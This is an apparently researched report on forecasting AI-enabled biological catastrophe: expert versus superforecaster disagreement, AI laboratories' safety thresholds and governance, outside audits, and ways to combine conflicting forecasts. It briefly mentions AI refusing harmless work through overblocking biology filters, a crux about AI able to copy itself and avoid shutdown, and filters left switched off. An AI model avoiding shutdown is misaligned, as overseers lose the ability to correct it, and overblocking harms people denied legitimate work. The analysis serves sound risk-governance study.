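Debate without much new evidence changed estimates even less. In the collaboration on AI risk, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%, so the two ranges did not overlap.

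Little of that movement came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously since the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

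Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the continued disagreement. Readers of the earlier tournament's results had suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI. In this project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

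The same thing happens outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when each theory holds but had not given up their own.

### What would change their minds

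Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%.

Even that question would do little. Take a typical pair of opponents, one at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%, who are 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, both would become more worried and the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's own forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is

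0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than before. The expected narrowing comes from the case where nothing alarming is found and the worried person becomes a little less worried, but the two would not converge on a midpoint.

The crux most relevant to misuse was whether people would come to expect the development of weapons or other technologies capable of causing extinction. The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.75% if that happened by 2030 and 0.19% if it didn't. The worried group's median was 25% in both cases. Evidence about weapons would therefore matter a good deal to the sceptics but hardly affect the worried group, whose main fear is an AI with its own goals.

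Participants also differed over whose change of mind would influence them. If several prominent researchers on AI alignment (keeping AI's goals in line with what people want) halved their own estimates, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Superforecasters becoming more concerned would influence the sceptics most. People reasonably expect that when someone whose judgment they trust changes their mind, there is good new evidence. But this means a finding could persuade one side largely because of who accepted it.

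### How to tell the explanations apart

The curse of expertise would be fairly easy to test. Virologists and computer-security professionals could each forecast how well novices will do in trials of both laboratory work and hacking exercises. If each profession overestimates novices only in its own field, the curse is the likely cause. If virologists also overestimate novice hackers, they may be generous to beginners in general or unused to small probabilities.

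Separating selection from exposure would take longer. Researchers could randomly sample members of a professional society and pay them enough that most reply, including those who find the subject dull. They could then ask new members the same questions again after several years. If newcomers are already as worried as their seniors, selection is the better explanation. If their estimates rise with time in the job, the work is probably changing their minds, though the cause could be the knowledge they gain as well as mere exposure.

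Researchers could test the effect of method by giving every participant the same historical data and the same account of how an attack might unfold, in random order. If specialists who see the history first give much lower estimates than those who see the account first, the starting point matters. Researchers could also repeat Parry and colleagues' follow-up, showing some forecasters only the trial's result, some only their colleagues' forecasts, some both and some neither. This would separate the effect of learning from the result from the effect of imitating colleagues.

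The effect of self-interest is harder to test, because nobody can assign careers at random. Scientists could still estimate the risk from their own laboratory and from an anonymous one with the same staff, equipment and safety record. Consistently lower estimates for their own would suggest a personal stake or misplaced confidence in their colleagues. To test the effect of restricted information, a government could ask officials with security clearances for forecasts before and after a classified briefing, then publish only the change in the group's median. This would show outsiders whether the information raises or lowers the estimate without revealing the information itself.

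## How do AI laboratories use expert judgment to set thresholds now?

Nobody has run most of these experiments yet, so AI laboratories have to make decisions without the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. To apply it, a company has to choose a hazard threshold, judge whether a model has crossed it, and decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

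A biologist's training is most useful for judging the model. How much remaining risk to accept is partly a question of values, and choosing the threshold involves both technical and value judgments. At all three companies, executives, boards or internal committees make these decisions. Outside specialists write tests, take part in trials, grade results and comment on reports, but they don't vote on the decisions.

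### The biological thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic asks its assessors to picture a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model has crossed CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist.

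OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in April 2025, also has two levels. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it helps experts create highly dangerous new ones. OpenAI may soon change this wording. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a model came close to the critical level for cyberattacks.

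Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main threshold at a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

The three companies measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed starting point matters because models improve in small steps. Suppose each of ten successive models raises novices' success rate by two percentage points. An expert who compares the tenth model with the ninth could honestly say that it gives little uplift, while one who compares it with the 2021 baseline would find a gain of 20 points.

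None of the companies puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". OpenAI defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition specifies how bad an attack would have to be, but not how much help towards one is too much, so the vagueness that Jackson and colleagues criticised remains.

Rewording a threshold can also change what experts have to judge. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model that made a state programme twice as fast without replacing any of its best scientists might have met the 2025 wording but wouldn't meet the current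 one. The newer wording is easier for a specialist to apply, because she can ask whether the model could do her own job, but it leaves out some help that a government might worry about.

### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and company leaders decide. | The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version. |
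| Whether a model has crossed it | In-house specialists assess the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the assessment. | The Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence and advises company leaders. | The company runs tests and consults internal and external experts "as needed". |
| How much remaining risk to accept | The same two executives decide. In some cases the board and the Trust must also approve. | Company leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides. |

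Anthropic describes its process in the most detail. Every three to six months, its own subject-matter experts draft a Risk Report on its models. Other staff criticise the draft, and the company "usually" also asks trusted outsiders with relevant expertise for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive all these comments and make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create.

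OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Executives can reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't say whether biology was the reason for either request.

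Google's framework leaves the most unspecified, including who accepts the remaining risk and when outside experts must take part. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment.

Google is more open about the factors it considers, which include how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often related attacks have happened. If past attempts at misuse are rare, safeguards "would not have to be so strong". This is the base-rate reasoning that superforecasters favour, and it has the same weakness here. Successful sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that risk estimates based on past attacks will nearly always be low, even for a model that has just made such attacks easier.

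None of the three frameworks has a rule for combining specialists' answers when they conflict. If a virologist thinks a model is dangerous and a biosecurity researcher doesn't, both opinions will appear in the evidence, and the executives decide whom to believe.

### Anthropic's judgments in autumn 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower weapons threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same month, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

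Crossing the lower threshold affects how Anthropic protects and sells a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has committed to a minimum set of protections at its weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include classifiers, which are automatic filters for dangerous requests and answers. The company also sells its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos, the same model with looser ones.

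In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams with scientific training used the model on two demanding research problems, and specialists graded the teams' reports. One problem was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare-earth elements. Neither is a weapon, so the exercise could test the relevant skills without anyone designing something dangerous.

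Some of the results suggest that Mythos 5.2 is very capable. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour days and a team of the same size, the participants did about 120 hours of work in 16 hours with Mythos 5.2.

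But CB-2 is about replacing a rare specialist, which is different from saving a good scientist time, and the evidence suggests that the model could not replace one. No report from this or any earlier model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were, and was bad at telling which technical details mattered. These are failures of judgment, and judgment is much of what a team would want from a world-leading specialist. The best report also came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests, though it is only one report, that the people's own expertise still mattered.

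This is a good use of domain experts because they tried the work themselves or graded it, so nobody had to guess how an imaginary attacker would do. But the experts still gave opinions, and the participants' claim that the work would have been impossible without the model is hard to check because the published extracts describe no comparison group without it.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what score would have changed it. If the next model gets 4 out of 10 for feasibility, Anthropic could say that it has improved modestly or that it has crossed the threshold. Setting the score in advance leaves a company less free to respond to surprises, but makes it harder to move the threshold once a valuable model is ready for sale. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

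Crossing the CB-2 threshold would commit Anthropic to less than the threshold's description might suggest. The company would extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, enough to hold off well-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to do so alone.

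### Do laboratories overstate the biological danger?

Some researchers think the laboratories' warnings go beyond the evidence. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed research on how AI might help an attacker, either through chatbots that supply information and plans or through specialised tools that design biological materials (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2025). They found that many of the studies were speculative, and others had immature methods or left out details needed to check them. The available evidence did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time.

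This is only partly a criticism from domain experts. Most of the team were AI researchers, and several worked at Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how strictly governments treat them. But their main criticism is about study design, and people don't need to be biologists to recognize the problem. A chatbot's good answers are evidence about one step of a long process, and the studies often provided little evidence about the other steps.

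The US National Academies' 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, draws on more biological expertise. Its committee focused on specialised design tools and concluded that these could help design fairly simple molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, and that turning any design into a physical product still took laboratory work. Part of that conclusion was soon out of date, because in September 2025 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for working bacteriophages, viruses that can't infect people. The scientists still had to build and test many candidates in a laboratory, so the committee's point about physical work holds.

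The laboratories reply that they have to act before anyone can prove the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent in July, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

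The timing of Active Site's trial supports this reply. Its results came out in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones it tested. A company that had waited for the findings would have sold its model without extra protections for months. Waiting would have done no harm here, since the trial found no significant uplift, but the company couldn't have known that in advance.

Much of the dispute is about who has to prove what. Peppin and colleagues ask whether anyone has shown that AI increases the risk. Even if no one has, a developer can still be unable to show that its model is safe. Precaution is then reasonable if safeguards impose little burden compared with the harm they might prevent, but it is a poor reason to tell the public that a model is dangerous.

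Anthropic previously said it couldn't rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold. It now says they have, which is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence. Newer models score higher on biology tests, and in Zhang and colleagues' study AI helped novices a great deal with problems on a computer. But the largest laboratory trial of novices so far covers only mid-2025 models, so the critics can fairly ask for a trial of newer ones.

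Safeguards also hinder domain experts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or an attack. Some of the people best able to judge the danger, such as virologists who want to use the model, are therefore among those who lose most from the restriction.

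### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Deciding how many requests to block means deciding how much risk to leave in place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain why frameworks give so little guidance on that decision. They distinguish capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice complete laboratory work, from risk thresholds, which state how much harm, or what chance of it, is too much. One of their examples of a risk threshold is that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

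Companies can test a capability by giving people the model and watching what they do, but a risk threshold also depends on factors this can't measure, such as how many people would attempt misuse. Someone has to estimate probabilities for those factors.

The choice of forecaster can then decide whether an AI model is judged too risky. Suppose a company refused to add more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In Righetti's model of a lone attacker, his own central estimate rose by 0.9 points once AI passed two tests, but his six experts' median rose by only 0.4. The same AI would therefore exceed the company's limit on his figures but not on theirs. The company could not wait to see who was right, because with forecasts 0.5 points apart, it would take about 460 years without an epidemic to favour the lower one by ten to one.

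Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk it considers too much, then work out which capabilities would create that much risk, and base its day-to-day decisions mainly on whether a model has those capabilities. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, because the people exposed to the danger have no say in a company's choice.

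This approach usefully separates the factual question from the value judgment. A biologist would estimate how a capability changes the risk, and someone with the authority to set the limit would do so. But any error in the forecasts carries over into the capability threshold derived from them, and a precise limit could make those forecasts look more reliable than they are.

Current frameworks are mostly about capabilities, but they already include judgments of probability, expressed in words. Google's "additional expected harm" combines how likely an attack is with how bad it would be. Anthropic says that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, and its Risk Reports must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized". To apply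 these phrases, each company must have some idea of the chance of an attack, but none attaches a figure to them that a forecaster could dispute.

Judging the remaining risk also requires knowing whether the safeguards are switched on, which is not a question of biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for about 11 months in exchanges with its contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. A virologist who judged the model's abilities correctly in February could still have been wrong about the remaining risk.

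### What brings in outsiders

A company has reasons to judge its own models leniently, so several new arrangements give outsiders a formal role. Most call for people who understand AI or are independent, but few call for expertise in biology.

Anthropic says its external reviewers must have "significant experience and expertise" in testing AI for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They must also have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The company may divide a report between reviewers by subject, so a biologist could read the section on weapons, but it doesn't commit to including a biologist.

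Anthropic must commission this review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A biological danger alone doesn't make the review compulsory, though the Trust can ask for one at other times. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. The two executives have normally approved the report by then, so the reviewers' opinion can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but it comes too late to affect this one. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

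OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's process. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarises it in detail. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before release, but the summary does not mention any qualifications they must have.

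OpenAI uses biology specialists such as SecureBio, which examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Executives can learn of a dangerous ability from such testing, but the testers don't decide whether to release the model. OpenAI says that it often publishes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards, and that it helps assessors publish more after checking their work for accuracy and confidential information.

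OpenAI gives its deepest outside access to AI experts. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine how well its models behave, its safeguards and its monitoring. All four specialise in AI, which suits those subjects. They may well find a broken filter that a virologist would miss, but they are less well placed to judge whether a novice could carry out a model's laboratory advice.

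Six US companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have also promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. The commitments announced so far set dates but don't specify what an auditor has to know.

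*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law signed in July that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits. An auditor can be independent without employing any biologists, so the value of these audits for judging biological risk will depend on whom the auditing firms hire. Confirming that a company followed its own procedure also does not show that the procedure's threshold is in the right place.

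Standards for AI auditors are still developing. OpenAI has announced support for four California bills, one each on a system of independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats, and protections for young people.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring domain expertise. Companies that sign the code, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for qualified outside evaluators to test models for severe risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed them, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

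The exception for a failed search could matter in biology, because few people understand both AI and virology and all the large developers will be looking for them at once. The code also lets companies define risk levels by what a model can do, and probability estimates are optional. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the code and California law, but said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. An outside biologist who tests an OpenAI model under the code will therefore probably measure it against a threshold that OpenAI chose.

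## How should a laboratory weigh insiders against outsiders?

The published frameworks contain no rule for combining conflicting forecasts, so a laboratory that consults both domain experts and superforecasters has to choose its own rule. It could weight everyone equally, or give more weight to people who do well on test questions. It could also ask each group only about the part of the problem it knows, or have the groups question each other's reasons before answering again. The choice of method can lead to opposite decisions from the same forecasts, although in some cases it makes no difference.

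### Equal weights

Equal weighting gives each of n people a weight of 1/n. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) calls this the most straightforward method. The laboratory doesn't need to know who forecasts well, but it still has to choose which kind of average to take.

In the 2022 tournament, the biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is

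(1% + 0.01%) / 2 ≈ 0.5%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p). Multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root gives

√(0.0101 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.001, or a probability of about 0.1%

Suppose a safeguard is justified only if the chance of extinction is above 0.2%. A laboratory that combines the forecasts using the arithmetic mean should adopt it, and one that uses the geometric mean should not, even though both have the same forecasts and give the groups the same weight.

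The better average depends on why the two groups disagree. If one group is right and the other wrong, and the laboratory thinks each is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability to act on. If both groups are estimating the same quantity with random error, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is more natural. Months of debate did little to narrow gaps like this one. That suggests a lasting disagreement more than random error, which favours the arithmetic mean.

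Both averages have a weakness. The arithmetic mean barely depends on the lower figure. If the superforecasters had said one in a billion, the mean would have fallen only from 0.505% to 0.5%. The geometric mean gives too much weight to a very confident sceptic, since the same change would have cut it from 0.1% to 0.0003%.

Weighting the groups unequally doesn't remove the problem. The arithmetic mean exceeds 0.2% once the experts have 19% of the weight, but the geometric mean exceeds it only once they have 65%. For any weight between those figures, whether the result exceeds 0.2% depends on which average the laboratory uses.

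"Equal" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one person, one vote. Only seven biorisk experts and 73 superforecasters took the final survey, so the experts would then have 9% of the weight. Even the arithmetic mean would be only about 0.1% if everyone held their group's median view. Adding outside estimates changes the result again. Williams compares the two groups' figures for extinction by any pathogen with four earlier estimates of similar outcomes, which range from 0.01% to 3.3%. The geometric mean of all six is about 0.23%, just above the line.

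### When the weights don't matter

A weighted average of insiders' and outsiders' risk estimates always lies between the two, so if both estimates fall on the same side of the decision threshold, no choice of weights can change the decision.

In the same tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.8%, and the experts put it at 3%. If another safeguard is justified when that chance is above 0.2%, both groups' forecasts support it. These forecasts also cover extinction, so a laboratory that can justify a safeguard on them alone doesn't need to settle the hundredfold dispute about extinction.

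In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on a troubleshooting test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Both groups' estimates are far above a threshold of 0.2% a year, so a laboratory using that threshold would do better to examine whether it is right than to debate how much weight to give each group.

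### Weights earned on test questions

The best-known way to give some people more weight is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each question, the organiser asks for a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert should think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

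These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would find 5% of the true answers in the first interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the last. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the measure of how far an expert departs from this pattern:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

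Here N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have fallen there. The calibration score, C, is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through luck. The table gives approximate scores for three invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| True answers in each interval, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
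|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3, 4, 3, 0 | 0.06 |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.0003 |

The third expert guessed too high, as the virologists did about novices in the laboratory trial.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question it is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the fraction of the question's whole plausible range that interval k covers. Narrower ranges score higher, and the expert's information score, I, is the average over all the questions. The weight is then

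weight ∝ C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than informativeness does. Even if the third expert's answers were twice as informative as the first's, the first would still get more than 1,500 times the weight.

Experts differ enough in accuracy to make weighting them by performance worthwhile. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

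Performance weighting beat equal weighting because it produced narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfect assessor would average 0.5. The advantage was much larger in studies whose best expert was very well calibrated. Performance weighting helps mainly by finding an excellent forecaster, so it does little for a panel that lacks one.

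Cooke helped write these evaluations, which is a reason for some caution. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early comparisons because they scored the method by its own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Testing the method on questions not used to set the weights addresses the second criticism. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the combined middle estimate was from the truth, which is not part of the formula. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did.

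But most of that improvement came from combining the experts' whole ranges, not from the weights. When the ranges were combined this way, equal weighting produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting did. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' middle values averaged 533, but combining their whole ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights.

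Analysts can also go wrong by averaging the ends of experts' ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, where both experts think the quantity is very unlikely to lie. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging the ends failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 studies. Combining the experts' distributions keeps both possibilities, so the laboratory can see that its experts disagree.

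The classical model also needs good test questions, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it fairly demanding to carry out. Questions that share a cause are a particular problem because one surprise, such as novices doing worse than everyone expected in a trial, makes a forecaster look wrong on every question it affects. In Calleo's simulations of this problem, the usual formula rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but no correction can supply the information lost when errors are correlated. By a formula in the same paper, twelve questions on which a forecaster's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another would be worth fewer than five independent questions.

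### The best forecasters of the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues provide a rough test of performance weighting for AI and biology by looking separately at the 15 people who best forecast the laboratory trial (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts). This amounts to giving those 15 equal weight and the other 62 none.

Their median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, against 0.3% for everyone.

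If a safeguard were justified only when the annual risk exceeded 0.2%, these figures would fall on opposite sides of that threshold, but the difference between them would be a poor reason to drop the safeguard. The middle half of the 15 best forecasters' answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold spread. Selecting for accuracy moved the median by less than a factor of two and left a very large disagreement. Parry and colleagues also call their choice of the top 20% arbitrary, though they tried other cut-offs. Nobody knows whether the 15 are better at forecasting outbreaks, since their scores come only from the trial.

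### Can anyone learn to forecast a catastrophe?

Whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another depends on how people acquired it. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe argue that experts judge probabilities well under two conditions. The task must match their professional work, including how they usually express uncertainty, and it must be learnable, which requires good data or regular feedback on past judgments.

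Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They give probabilities every day, soon learn what happened, and are very well calibrated. Experience isn't enough without attention to results. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one study found them no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur.

Superforecasters meet the conditions for questions that resolve within months. Virologists get constant feedback on their own experiments but less on how beginners would manage alone. Neither group has had feedback on engineered pandemics, and Wright and colleagues expect experts without feedback to do about as badly as lay people. Forecasting the laboratory trial well is therefore good evidence of skill at forecasting the next trial. It is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting outbreaks, which also depend on motives and public health, and almost no evidence of skill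 at forecasting extinction.

Safeguards make it even harder to learn whether a judgment of risk was right. Wright and colleagues borrow the example of a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly. When they tip badly, he concludes that he was right, though his service may have caused the bad tips. Similarly, if a laboratory restricts a model and no attack follows, it cannot tell from that alone whether the restriction prevented an attack or whether none would have occurred anyway.

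Wright and colleagues think that when feedback is impossible, the most an analyst can do is make sure a person's judgments are consistent with one another. This would have helped the tournament's biorisk experts, whose forecasts for bioweapon attacks were hard to reconcile with their forecasts for engineered pandemics. A facilitator could have shown each expert both answers and asked whether they were consistent. However, two studies by Wright and other researchers found no relationship between consistency and accuracy.

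### Giving each group its own link

If people are reliable only where they have had feedback, a laboratory could split the risk into links and ask each group about the link it knows:

risk = practitioners' estimate of who is able × terrorism researchers' estimate of who would try × ...

In the first section's invented example, the virologist expected 10,000 deaths a year and the terrorism researcher expected 100, because they disagreed about how many people would try an attack. The arithmetic mean of their totals is 5,050 and the geometric mean is 1,000, but both give weight to the virologist's guess about terrorists. Taking the number of attempts from the terrorism researcher alone gives 100 deaths a year.

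The method's accuracy depends on choosing the right group for each link. Virologists, who seem well suited to judge novices' laboratory skill, expected more than four times as many successes without AI as the trial found. Using their estimate in the chain would make the final risk more than four times too high. Smaller errors also compound, so five links that are each twice too high make the total 32 times too high. A laboratory should therefore use trial data instead of opinion when it has any, and otherwise assign links to groups by their past accuracy where it can.

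Splitting the problem makes forecasts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Wright and colleagues describe a study in which forecasts built from parts were no better calibrated than direct ones. People may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the parts. Murray and colleagues therefore draw all the values in each simulation run from a single expert, which keeps that person's assumptions together. Assigning links to different groups removes that protection, so every group would need to work from the same written scenario and know what the others had estimated.

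Domain experts may be more useful for checking a link's estimated probability than for estimating it from scratch. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This tested only one person in one field, but it would be cheap to repeat with virologists.

### Discussion before the final answer

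When superforecasters probe the experts' reasons before a second round of answers, a simple model of what happens to each person's estimate is

second estimate = (1 − a) × first estimate + a × the others' estimate

where a is how far the person moves. The discussion improves the average if accurate people move less than inaccurate ones, and Wright and colleagues report that this happened in a study of Delphi panels.

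Suppose the true figure is 5%, and one person estimates 6% and another 30%. Their mean is 18%. If, after a discussion, the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second's estimate and the second moves halfway towards the first's, their new estimates are 8.4% and 18%, and the mean falls to 13.2%. If the more accurate person moved further instead, the mean would rise, away from the true figure.

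Discussion is best at resolving disagreements caused by misunderstandings or missing facts. It does much less to resolve differences in worldview, as the debates about AI and extinction showed. The ransomware study had no comparison group without superforecasters, so nobody knows whether the superforecasters' questions made the experts more accurate.

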